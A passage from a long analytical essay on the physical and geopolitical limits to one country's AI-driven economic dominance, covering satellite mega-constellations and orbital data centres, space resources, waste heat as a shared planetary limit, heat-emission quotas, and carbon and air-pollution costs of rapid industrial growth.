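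The practical limit on the number of satellites depends mostly on how rarely they fail. Shi and Christensen list safety standards that look strict for one satellite: a 99% chance of proper disposal, a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision and a 1-in-10,000 risk of hurting someone on the ground. If a million satellites only just met these standards, 10,000 would be left dead in orbit, there would be 1,000 collisions, and about 100 people would be injured or killed. If each satellite lasted five years, the same would happen with every replacement generation. A well-run constellation would probably do much better, though Blue Origin and Starcloud have little or no experience of running satellites.

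### What states have complained about

States have argued about satellites since the Cold War and have so far handled those disputes through diplomacy. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

In December 2021 China told the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice come so close to its space station that the station had to move. The United States replied that the chance of collision had been too low to require a warning. Four years later a Starlink executive said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that the operator had shared no data. In September 2026 *China pretende lanzar cerca de 200.000 satélites mientras EE.UU. denuncia comportamientos atípicos* (Baranda,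 2026) reported that Washington was denouncing "atypical" behaviour as China pressed ahead with plans to launch about 200,000 satellites.

Iran has complained to the ITU that Starlink provides internet service inside Iran without permission. The ITU's regulatory board largely sided with Iran, but it cannot switch off satellites, and smuggled terminals kept working there.

Even friendly countries have reason for concern. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). Like everyone else outside the United States, Canada had no vote on the licence.

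### What computing in orbit would add

Companies want to put data centres in space mainly because of the sunlight. A panel in constant sunlight produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Google puts the figure at up to eight times, as reported in KSBY's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* (2026). The satellites don't need overnight batteries, grid connections or local planning permission. They also release their heat directly into space, which would matter a great deal if heat from industry on the ground began to warm the planet.

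Forethought's estimates depend on the cost of launches. Getting a kilogram into orbit now costs about $1,500. At about $250, solar power in space would cost the same as an off-grid supply on Earth, and at about $100 a whole orbital data centre would cost about the same as one on the ground. Starship, a very large rocket that SpaceX intends to reuse, might lower the cost to $50. It had flown 11 times by early 2026, but SpaceX had not yet reused an upper stage. Cooling would account for only 2% to 5% of the total cost, though many people regard it as a fatal problem. Repairs are a bigger worry because nobody can replace a chip that fails in orbit, so the builder would need almost 40% more solar panels, radiators and other supporting equipment over five years.

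Leaving aside scenarios in which AI transforms the economy, Forethought expects orbital data centres to be insignificant before 2030 but thinks they could plausibly host much of the new capacity in the 2030s. Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX describes the technology as early-stage and unproven in its own filings to investors. Google launched a prototype in October 2026, and a Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation has launched 12 working satellites.

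Low orbit would add very little power for a leader trying to outgrow its rivals. SpaceX's first design supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts, so a million satellites would supply 0.12 TW. That is about a quarter of the electricity the United States generates today, but only 4% of all the energy it uses. To produce 90% of world output, even if its rivals did not grow, the country would need 81 TW, or 675 million such satellites. Generating 0.12 TW on the ground would take about 6,000 square kilometres of solar panels, roughly the area of Delaware, so a shortage of land is not a reason for America to use orbit.

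Binder's estimates imply that today's chips need 400 watts to do the work of one brain. At that rate, Starmind would do the mental work of 300 million people, which could speed up research but wouldn't produce materials such as steel.

### Launch sites, warning radars and missile shields

Contact between rivals in low orbit, when it does happen, is unusually dangerous, because states keep many of the satellites they use to watch one another's armies there, and every rocket leaving the Earth passes through it.

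In Forethought's slower scenario, about 1,100 Starship launches put 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. At that rate, Starmind would take 33,000 launches, and replacing its satellites every five years would take about 18 launches a day. The whole world made a little over 300 orbital launches in 2025. The launches would leave soot and metal in the upper atmosphere, and they would look much like missiles to a warning radar. In 1995 Russian officers took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Eighteen launches a day might make such mistakes less likely, because operators would get used to them, but an attacker could also hide a missile among them.

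A rival would find it hard to tell what each satellite carried. China has built orbital computing into its military and intelligence strategy, according to *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) from NSDPI, a security institute at the University of Virginia. The Pentagon buys a military version of Starlink. NASA has warned that laser links of the kind Starcloud wants could interrupt observations and damage sensitive detectors. A government whose spy satellite went blind at a tense moment might not believe it was an accident. In its *Consolidated Opposition* (2026) to critics of Starmind, SpaceX promised to work with NASA on debris and collisions, but it has no comparable arrangement with China's armed forces.

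The most serious fear concerns missile defence. An interceptor in low orbit could hit a missile in its first few minutes, while it is slow and its exhaust is easy to see. Satellites keep moving, so a defender needs a very large number to keep enough in range. A study group of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten modern North Korean missiles fired together would take about 16,000 interceptors. That number looks impractical now, but less so for a country able to launch a million satellites. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not interceptors. A rival might therefore see the launch industry itself as a threat to its ability to retaliate, long before anyone put a weapon on a satellite.

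Like floating solar plants, satellites would also be tempting targets because destroying one kills nobody. A country with few satellites would lose far less from a debris cascade than a country with a million. The United States, Russia, China and India have all shown they can shoot satellites down.

### Davidson's argument about space resources

The second half of Davidson's argument in the Forethought essay concerns the larger resources far beyond the orbits nearest the Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could use the rest might raise its output a billionfold if it had enough materials.

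Davidson asks, but does not settle, whether a country could take more than 99% of the solar system's energy without already producing more than 99% of the world's output. On a simple view it could not. If the United States had 60% of world output, it might take only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. To get more, it would need some advantage from arriving first, or it would have to persuade others that it would never threaten their sovereignty.

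His other point doesn't need any such advantage. On Earth, rivals would catch up once a leader had reached the limits of technology. But a leader with 90% of world output would make its lead permanent if it took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead, because rivals that matched its technology would still have only a tenth of the energy.

The case for a first-mover advantage rests mostly on compound growth. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun in about 31 years, assuming each collector took five years to build. Nearly all the material would come in the last four years. Whoever was a few years ahead by then would have several times as much power as their rivals. The leader might also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

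However, a head start matters only if the others wait, and countries with the same machines would have strong reason to begin at once. Space also has plenty of room. An economy already using 1,000 TW could double another 37 times before it used all the Sun's light, assuming 30% efficiency. Even if the leader took an enormous amount, more would remain than any latecomer could use for decades. A few kinds of site are scarce, such as the hills near the Moon's south pole that get sunlight for most of the year and are close to craters containing ice.

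The law gives latecomers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty forbids claims to territory but doesn't clearly forbid keeping what is mined, and a 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have made the Moon's resources a common heritage, like those of the seabed, but no leading space power joined. The American-led Artemis Accords endorse "safety zones" around equipment on the Moon. China and Russia have not signed the accords and plan their own lunar base.

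A leading country could still shut its rivals out of space by force, most easily near the Earth. Interceptors that can stop a missile shortly after launch can also stop a rocket carrying mining robots. A system able to keep rivals out of space would therefore also threaten their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and they would have to treat it as such a threat. This seems the strongest reason to doubt that a country could take over the solar system while its rivals stood by. The country would have to be so far ahead that its rivals could no longer stop it, and it would then already be dominant.

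### Whether leaving removes the collision

Moving industry off the planet means building it from materials already in space. The 80 million tonnes of copper for one American doubling would fill more than half a million Starships, and launching it would cost $4 trillion even at $50 a kilogram, about five times the price of the copper. A leader would do better to send a small set of machines to the Moon or an asteroid and have them build copies of themselves.

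That would solve the crowding problem. A seed factory of 10,000 tonnes would need 67 launches (not counting the extra flights to refuel rockets on their way to the Moon), too few to crowd low orbit noticeably. But if the machines doubled every year, as factories on Earth might, they would take 13 years to grow to 80 million tonnes. Binder's transition model has the United States growing 27-fold in seven to ten years, so most of the contacts with rivals on Earth would already have happened by the time space industry could relieve the pressure on land, ore and sea. Machines that doubled every month would change this, because the same growth would take 13 months.

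Industry in space helps its owner dominate the Earth only if it sends something back, whether goods, weapons, data or beamed power. All of these would pass through low orbit, and the beamed power would end up as heat on the ground, like any other power used there.

If the leading country plans to move its industry into space, waiting becomes more dangerous for its rivals. A country that falls behind on Earth can hope to catch up once the leader runs out of room. If Davidson is right that space would make the lead permanent, rivals lose that hope, and their best time to interfere is while the leader's plans still depend on a few launch sites and on satellites that a missile can reach. Moving industry off the planet would probably spare rivals' land and seas later, but it would bring the two sides into contact sooner, in the orbits where rivals are most nervous.

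An early agreement on how to divide space might avoid that. On 26 November 2026 the ITU's members adopted their first resolution on radio frequencies for exploring the Moon, which China, Russia and Brazil had proposed. It gives no country exclusive use of any band, and ten countries have already filed for lunar satellites. The resolution is a small step and concerns only radio, but rivals agreed on it one day after the United States licensed a million satellites without consulting them. China can still bargain this way because it launches its own rockets and could one day fill its own orbits. A country with no hope of doing either would have much less to offer in return for a share.

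## Waste heat as a limit that all countries share

A leader that built only on its own land, bought minerals from willing sellers and stayed out of the high seas and low orbit would still affect every other country by warming the planet. Part of the warming would come from carbon dioxide, which the leader could avoid by giving up fossil fuels. The rest would come from waste heat, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. 80,000 Hours calls the Earth's ability to release this heat the hardest physical limit to engineer around.

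### From energy use to warming

Most energy becomes heat soon after people use it. A computer chip turns electricity into heat immediately, while a motor turns it into movement, which friction then turns into heat. A little energy escapes into space as light and a little stays stored in refined metal, but the world's waste heat is close to its total energy use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts that use at 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, or 20 TW. Other estimates range from 18 to 23 TW.

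Spreading 20 TW of waste heat over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres gives 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²). This is a radiative forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance that warms or cools it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives a forcing of about 2.7 W/m² for the greenhouse gases people have added, so waste heat is still a very minor cause of warming.

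The planet warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. Climate scientists' central estimate is that each degree of warming lets it shed about 1.2 W/m² more. Therefore:

eventual warming in °C = power in watts / (5.1 × 10¹⁴ × 1.2)

Waste heat from today's 20 TW of energy use warms the Earth by about 0.03 °C. At 1,000 TW, the forcing would be about 2 W/m² and the warming about 1.6 °C. Each additional 600 TW or so adds one degree.

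The figure of 1.2 is the least certain part of this calculation. Its likely range is about 1 to 1.6, so 1,000 TW would cause between 1.2 and 2 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam use a simpler formula, equivalent to 3.3 W/m² per degree, which gives only 0.6 °C. It leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, and they say it probably underestimates the warming.

The warming would also lag behind energy use, because the oceans take decades to heat up. An economy that doubled its energy use every year could pass 1,000 TW before much of the warming could be measured, so governments would have to act on calculations alone.

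### How much heat dominance would release

Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and a quarter of the 20 TW, and that energy use grows in step with output. The growth multiples worked out earlier then give these totals:

| Leader's share of output | Rivals' growth | Leader's growth | World energy use | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 3-fold | 30 TW | 0.05 °C |
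| 90% | none | 27-fold | 150 TW | 0.25 °C |
| 99% | none | 297-fold | 1,500 TW | 2.5 °C |
| 50% | half as fast as the leader's | 9-fold | 90 TW | 0.15 °C |
| 90% | half as fast as the leader's | 729-fold | 4,050 TW | 6.6 °C |

An American leader would start with about 3 TW instead of 5, which lowers these totals by about a third for the 90% cases.

If rivals' economies don't grow, a leader can reach 90% of world output while adding about as much warming as greenhouse gases now add in a decade. That would give rivals grounds to complain, but hardly a reason to fight. If they grow half as fast as the leader, reaching the same share causes more than 6 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam treat a rapid 6 °C rise as enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, citing simulations of how extinctions spread from one species to another. Their own formula leaves out feedbacks and still gives 2.4 °C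 at this level of power use.

If its rivals kept growing, a country could not reach 99% of world output on Earth at today's energy use per unit of output. That would take about 445,000 TW, more than three times the sunlight the planet absorbs.

As with land, how soon waste heat matters therefore depends on how well rivals keep up. A leader that pulled away quickly might never approach the limit, while two countries racing each other could reach it together without either becoming dominant.

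### What the published studies calculate

Most researchers who have studied this limit ask how long ordinary growth could last. In work described by UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, the physicist Thomas Murphy extended the historical trend of a tenfold rise in energy use each century. On that path, the world would use 1,000 TW by 2200, and Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water a little over 400 years from now. Murphy says this demonstrates that the trend must end and is not a prediction.

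Balbi and Lingam, who study planets that might support life, calculate that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year. They count from around 1800, when the world used about a thirtieth of today's energy. They judge habitability by liquid water, which a planet begins to lose in large amounts at about 57 °C. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) sets a limit of 7 °C for warming from waste heat and greenhouse gases combined, and finds that an economy growing at 2% a year would reach it within a few centuries at best.

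Two studies from 2026 apply the same physics to AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the planet would reach 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. The number of years is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate of energy use, which gives 1,000 years at 1%, 333 at 3% and 67 at 15%. AI's electricity use has recently grown at 15% a year, and they apply that rate to all the world's energy use from the start. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and at 15% a year it would need about 40 years to match today's total energy use. They conclude that solar power in space is the obvious next step. Smith works for Blue Origin, which wants to put data centres in orbit.

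In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a speculative paper about the end of industrial civilisation, the economist Naudé (2026) assumes that superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year. In this scenario, waste heat boils the oceans about 26 years after the AI's invention. Naudé says that energy use would grow at 31.5% a year, but divides by 35% to get 26 years. Using 31.5% gives 30 years, a figure that also appears in the paper.

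Governments would start to quarrel over waste heat before the oceans boiled. The table below shows how long growing energy use would take to cause lower levels of warming, starting from 20 TW.

| Eventual warming | World energy use | Doublings from today | Tenfold growth per century | 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 610 TW | 4.9 | 150 years | 23 years | 5 years |
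| 2 °C | 1,220 TW | 5.9 | 180 years | 27 years | 6 years |
| 6 °C | 3,670 TW | 7.5 | 230 years | 35 years | 7½ years |
| Boiling | about 220,000 TW | 13.4 | 400 years | 62 years | 13 years |

World energy use has grown about 30-fold since 1800, and the waste heat from another 30-fold rise would warm the Earth by one degree. An industrial explosion could cause that rise in five years, or in five months if output doubled every month, which Shulman thinks is possible.

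Forecasts of this kind have failed before. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) recounts that in 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed energy use would keep growing at 7% a year and put the heat limit at about 2050. Growth then slowed to about 2%. The heat calculation is reliable, but any date depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which is a guess.

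AI uses about 0.05 TW of electricity, which adds 0.0001 W/m² of heat when averaged over Earth's surface. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) proposes AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary" and warns that accumulating heat will cross critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years, but AI's contribution is far too small to support that claim. The heat now building up in the oceans comes almost entirely from greenhouse gases.

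### Why the source of energy matters

Using coal, oil, gas or uranium adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, and so would using hydrogen in a fusion reactor. All of this heat counts toward the limit, including the heat that power stations throw away. A fission reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it delivers. Power beamed down from satellites also counts, because most of the sunlight they collect would otherwise have missed the Earth.

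Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the surface beneath them would have reflected. The electricity they generate also ends up as heat, but most of the light they capture would have warmed the ground anyway. Wind and hydroelectric power also use energy that the Sun has already supplied.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, a perfectly black solar panel that turned all its light into power would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, and the heat they add depends more on how reflective the ground under them is than on the planet's average, which includes a lot of cloud. Bright desert sand reflects about 35% of sunlight and a panel about 10%, so panels there absorb an extra quarter of the light to deliver a fifth of it as electricity. The added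 heat is at least as great as the power, but less than half of what a reactor releases for the same power. Panels over forest or open sea add almost nothing because those surfaces are nearly as dark as the panels.

The sites a leader would choose first for solar power thus warm the planet more than the alternatives. Deserts are sunny and nearly empty, but panels there warm the planet most. Panels on the open sea would warm it less because the water is already dark, but rivals use the sea too.

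This exception also explains Shulman's budget of 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10,000 to 20,000 TW. If that power came from reactors, the forcing would be 20 to 39 W/m² and the planet would become uninhabitable. Shulman says that if we built too many nuclear plants, "eventually the oceans would boil". The budget is plausible only for solar power, mostly at sea.

A leader can therefore use reactors to save land or solar panels to limit waste heat, but it can't do both. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that thin-film panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 TW. Holding a 90% share against growing rivals would take 4,050 TW, or panels on about two-thirds of the Earth's land. Building around 100 TW of Binder's design would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium, though iodine could come from seawater and other designs might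 avoid caesium.

Countries that want to grow quickly have reason to choose energy sources that add heat, since an economy running on present-day solar plants would grow much more slowly. A leading country that feared being overtaken might build whatever worked fastest and put off the heat problem.

### Warming at home

Wind spreads heat around the planet, but the region that releases it warms first and most. Toshiaki Ichinose and colleagues estimated in 1999 that buildings and traffic in central Tokyo gave off more than 400 W/m² during the day, more than the average sunlight there. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that, even without an industrial explosion, heat from energy use will warm whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100.

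In one of these forecasts, a 2009 climate simulation by Mark Flanner, the continental United States and western Europe release about 1.2 W/m² of waste heat and warm by around half a degree. The United States would need 81 TW to produce 90% of world output if its rivals' economies did not grow. Using all of that on its own land would release about 9 W/m² if none of it were solar. If warming grew in proportion, a rough assumption, the country would warm by 3 to 4 °C, while the world as a whole would warm by less than 0.2 °C.

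Waste heat warms the country that releases it more than it warms distant countries, so the leader has a selfish reason to hold back or use solar power. That reason is much stronger than with carbon dioxide, which warms the emitter no more than anyone else. Neighbours would also have cause to complain early. Canada and Mexico would notice American heat long before China did, and Japan and South Korea would notice China's. A leader could protect its own cities by moving its plants to the coast and cooling them with seawater, but this would pass more of the heat to the ocean.

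### Why the limit is political

No state owns the planet's capacity to shed heat, and no treaty rations it. Satellite operators have to file for radio frequencies, but a country could release 100 TW of heat without anyone's permission. If the world could tolerate one degree of warming from waste heat, it could release about 610 TW in total, and the countries that grew first would use up that allowance.

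A heat limit could prevent the late catching-up that Davidson expects by making it dangerous for everyone. Suppose a leader had reached 99% of output and the world was using 1,500 TW. A rival that tried to match the leader would roughly double the world's power use and raise the warming from 2.5 °C to nearly 5 °C. The leader could truthfully say that the planet couldn't withstand a second industrial explosion, and demand that the rival stop.

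The smaller rival would have done almost nothing to cause the heat problem, and it could refuse to limit its own growth to help solve it. If it had nuclear weapons, the dominant country couldn't safely force it to switch off its reactors. Waste heat may therefore lead to confrontation, with the dominant country threatening the smaller rival to keep it from growing.

Shulman compares heat with climate change as a global issue and suggests that governments might hand out "heat emission quotas or credits". He raises the idea while discussing how evenly wealth would be spread after automation, and says the shares could follow population, past economic contribution, a roughly even split or some mixture. The choice would matter enormously to a leader and its main rival:

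| Way of dividing 610 TW | US quota | US growth allowed | China's quota | China's growth allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 26 TW | 9-fold | 105 TW | 19-fold |
| By present output | 153 TW | 51-fold | 104 TW | 19-fold |
| By present energy use | 92 TW | 31-fold | 168 TW | 31-fold |
| Equally among 193 states | 3 TW | almost none | 3 TW | a cut of over 40% |

The quota formula most generous to the United States gives it a quarter of the total, six times as much as a division by population would, so each government would fight hard for the formula it prefers. Under any of these formulas, a cap with fixed quotas would in effect be an agreement that no country will outgrow another, except by using solar power or getting more output from each unit of energy. Rivals would push hard for such a cap, but a leader confident of winning would have little reason to sign it.

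Trade in quotas would change this. If governments allocated waste-heat quotas by population and a leading country bought all of them except China's and Russia's, it would hold about 80% of the total. Small countries might gladly sell, since the income could make their citizens rich. China and Russia could object that the leading country was buying its way to dominance, but the sellers would have consented.

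### Whether efficiency could remove the limit

If the energy needed per unit of output fell to a quarter of today's level, the 4,050 TW case would need about 1,000 TW, and the warming would drop from 6.6 °C to 1.7 °C. Electrification and better computer chips could provide part of this reduction, and would also ease the limit on land, but heavy industry is already fairly close to the minimum energy its chemistry requires. Computing could in principle become much more efficient, since the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

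The weakness in this reply is that efficiency would have to keep improving as fast as output grew. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model an economy in which heat damages production and long-run growth can be only as fast as the fall in heat per unit of output. From 1970 to 2022, world output per person grew 1.9% a year and energy use 1.5%, so they set the historical improvement in efficiency at 0.4% a year. If that rate continues in the model, waste heat cuts output per person by 19% in 2200 and by two-thirds in 2300, compared with an economy without heat damage. If heat per unit of output instead falls by 2% a year, the damage disappears.

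These results are not forecasts, because the model fixes the pace of invention, whereas in reality rising damage would make heat-saving inventions more profitable. But an economy that doubled its output every year would have to halve its heat per unit of output every year to avoid warming the planet, and at the historical pace a halving takes about 170 years. AI might produce a burst of improvements lasting several doublings, but it could not reduce the energy used in steelmaking below the minimum its chemistry requires.

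Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, try to settle the long-running argument between natural scientists, who tend to stress finite resources, and economists, who tend to stress invention. In their model, waste heat never limits growth under some plausible assumptions and limits it in a few hundred years under others. The model starts from growth of about 1.2% a year, which leaves time for efficiency to improve enough to avoid the limit. An industrial explosion would reach the limit in a few years.

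Cheaper computing may also lead people to do more of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that AI could cut waste across the economy, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships, but that markets would tend to use the savings for more computing and output. Their essay is speculative and doesn't measure the size of either effect. But the mechanism fits a race for dominance well, since a leader trying to outgrow its rivals has no reason to leave spare energy unused.

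Artificial cooling would offset the warming from waste heat without reducing the heat itself. Reflecting an extra 0.6% of incoming sunlight would roughly balance 1,000 TW of waste heat, but it would affect every country and give whoever ran it control over everyone's climate.

### Whether governments could agree on a cap

A cap on heat would be easier to check than many arms agreements. Power stations are large, satellites can detect their heat, and nobody can run an economy of hundreds of terawatts in secret. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a similar search for alien industry by the infrared glow of its waste heat. Telling solar power from other sources would be harder, since inspectors would need to know what kind of ground each panel covered.

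According to the same paper, the main difficulty today is getting countries to cooperate even on limiting fossil fuels. Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992 and are still arguing over how much each should cut. If output doubled every year, the world's waste heat would rise from an eighth of the limit to the full limit in three years.

Competition would also give countries a reason to exceed any limit, a subject that Moorhouse covers with Binder. Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that a country can restrict nuclear power and lose little, but a country that restricts an industrial explosion risks being at the mercy of one that doesn't, so all the great powers would have to agree. He doubts that voters would accept a drastic limit once they knew that further growth could cure their diseases. He is reasonably hopeful that governments would avoid the very fastest pace,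 for example with a doubling every year instead of every month. Even that slower pace would produce enough waste heat for one degree of warming in five years.

Governments would be more likely to agree on a cap on waste heat before anyone knew who was ahead. Shulman makes this argument about AI in general, reasoning that each side would probably fear being helpless more than it would value being dominant. Once one country had a clear lead, it would be giving up a victory by agreeing to a cap.

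Even a late agreement to limit waste heat would still help. Unlike carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, waste heat is no longer produced once the machines stop, and most of the warming it caused during a short burst of growth would fade within a few decades.

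## Carbon emissions, air pollution and attempts to cool the planet

Using energy always produces heat, but it produces carbon dioxide only if the energy comes from burning something. A country can therefore grow while emitting less. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil-fuel emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. CSIRO expects the world's fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Land clearing and other land-use changes bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes.

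Those 40 economies grew at ordinary rates, and clean energy barely keeps pace even with that growth. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. Emissions from power stations fell by 0.9%, but total emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose by 0.7%.

Faster growth could push a country towards either clean energy or fossil fuels. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models what American utilities would build by 2035. In one scenario, higher demand from data centres more than doubles new solar capacity. In another, where conditions favour fossil fuels, it mostly leads to more gas plants.

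### What a country gives up by going clean

Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the fastest possible growth of an automated economy under different power supplies. The rates below assume emergency working hours and 2030 costs for clean power, and leave out construction delays and consumption.

| Power supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
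| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 10½ months | 52-fold |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months | 18-fold |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months | 12-fold |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18½ months | 9-fold |

After five years, a country that chose solar would thus be less than a fifth the size of a rival that started out equal but burned fossil fuels. Even if it started with twice the rival's output, it would lose its lead in about two years. A government that feared losing a race for dominance would be unlikely to accept such a large disadvantage voluntarily.

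Solar's disadvantage shrinks as fuel gets scarcer, and oil would run short within two doublings. A solar-powered country with a twofold lead over a rival already slowed by costly oil and gas would keep that lead for more than five years. The most tempting plan is therefore to burn fuel for the first two doublings and then switch to solar, which would save about 16 months compared with using solar from the start.

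Solar plants without batteries give a growth rate of 0.68, close to the rate for fossil fuels, so solar power slows growth mostly because of the need to store power for the night. A country that used solar power by day and gas by night might grow almost as fast as one that used only fossil fuels, and emit perhaps half as much. Binder doesn't model that mixture, but it seems the most likely choice for a country that mainly wants to win but cares somewhat about the climate.

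### The carbon in one doubling

Even an economy that runs on clean power must first build its factories and power plants, and today's methods of making steel and cement emit a lot of carbon. Three rough calculations show how much it would take to build a second copy of everything the world has now.

The simplest way to estimate the carbon dioxide emitted in building a second economy the size of today's is to add up the main materials. Scrap can't supply an expansion, so a second copy of the 30 billion tonnes of steel now in use would have to come from ore. At about 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, that would emit 66 billion tonnes. Roughly 100 billion tonnes of cement, at 0.6 tonnes each, would add 60 billion, and aluminium and copper about 20 billion. Suppose the new economy also ran on 10 TW of solar power, half of what the world uses now, because electric machines waste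 less energy. That would take panels with a midday capacity of about 50 TW. Making them would add 30 billion tonnes, at 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per kilowatt, which is typical of today's largely coal-powered panel factories. The total is about 180 billion tonnes.

That leaves out lorries, diggers, engineering firms and much else. *Carbon footprint of the construction sector is projected to double by 2050* (Li, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) counts the whole supply chain and attributes 12.2 billion tonnes to construction in 2022, a third of the world's emissions. Cement, bricks and metals caused over half of that. Cement makers add about 4% a year to the cement in use, so if other construction proceeds at the same pace, a full copy would take 25 years' worth of building, which would emit about 300 billion tonnes.

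The highest figure comes from Binder's estimate of the fuel that went into today's capital stock: 500 billion barrels of oil, 38 trillion cubic metres of gas and 130 billion tonnes of coal. Burning that much releases about 550 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and heating limestone to make cement would add about 40 billion. The estimate covers vehicles and machinery, but it also includes fuel burned over a century in inefficient furnaces that nobody would build again.

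The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming below a given level. CSIRO puts it at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C of warming since the 19th century, 510 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,035 billion for 2 °C.

| Basis of the estimate | Carbon dioxide from one world doubling | Share of 1.5 °C budget | Share of 1.7 °C budget | Share of 2 °C budget |
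|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main materials and panels | 180 billion tonnes | 120% | 35% | 17% |
| All construction | 300 billion tonnes | 200% | 59% | 29% |
| All fuel used to build today's stock | 590 billion tonnes | 390% | 116% | 57% |

All of these estimates are uncertain. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 studies and found that most global estimates for the same category, such as buildings, differ by up to 140%. But even if the lowest figure were a third too high, one doubling would use most of the 1.5 °C budget. IGCC, a yearly scientific update on the state of the climate, puts that budget even lower, at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about three years of present emissions. The 1.5 °C target is nearly lost with or without an industrial explosion. The 2 °C target could still be met after one doubling built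 with present methods, but probably not after three.

If the United States has about 16% of the world's capital stock, matching its share of energy use, doubling that stock once would emit roughly 30 to 95 billion tonnes of CO2. Growing 27-fold, enough to reach 90% of world output if rivals didn't grow, would emit 750 to 2,450 billion tonnes. That would warm the planet by 0.3 to 1.1 °C, more than the waste heat from the same expansion. As with copper, the true figure should be lower, because the country would mostly be building factories, not houses.

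Cleaner methods exist for much of this. *Timely deployment of best-in-class technologies to enable development and decarbonise construction* estimates that the best available construction technology could cut emissions by about 73% by 2050 compared with business as usual. Steelmakers can replace coal with hydrogen. Cement is harder to decarbonise because more than half its emissions come from the limestone itself. Building the clean power plants is a small part of the problem. *Recycling fossil infrastructure for cleaner energy transitions* cites median estimates of 0.93 billion tonnes of steel and 6.5 billion tonnes of concrete for the world's energy transition. Producing these materials would emit under 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than the world now emits in a month.

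A rich enough leader could also undo the damage. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air need about two megawatt-hours per tonne, so removing 750 billion tonnes over ten years would take 17 TW, about a fifth of the power that an American economy grown 27-fold would use. Carbon would therefore limit growth less than heat would, provided that the leader kept a promise to clean up after it had won, which its rivals could not force it to do.

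### Pollution that crosses borders within days

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and does its harm over decades. Sulphur dioxide from coal plants and smelters stays in the air for only a few days, but in that time it can travel a thousand kilometres and form acid rain and fine particles that damage lungs and hearts. Neighbouring countries would notice this pollution long before any change in the climate. Qiang Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Chinese air pollution in 2007 caused about 65,000 early deaths outside China, about 3,000 of them in western Europe and the United States.

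Chimney scrubbers remove more than 90% of the sulphur, and China cut its sulphur emissions by more than two-thirds after 2006 while its economy kept growing. A fast-growing country that left out scrubbers to save a few months would be choosing to poison its neighbours, and they would probably see it that way. South Korea has complained for years about dust and smog from China, but its government has responded with joint research and diplomatic talks, not sanctions.

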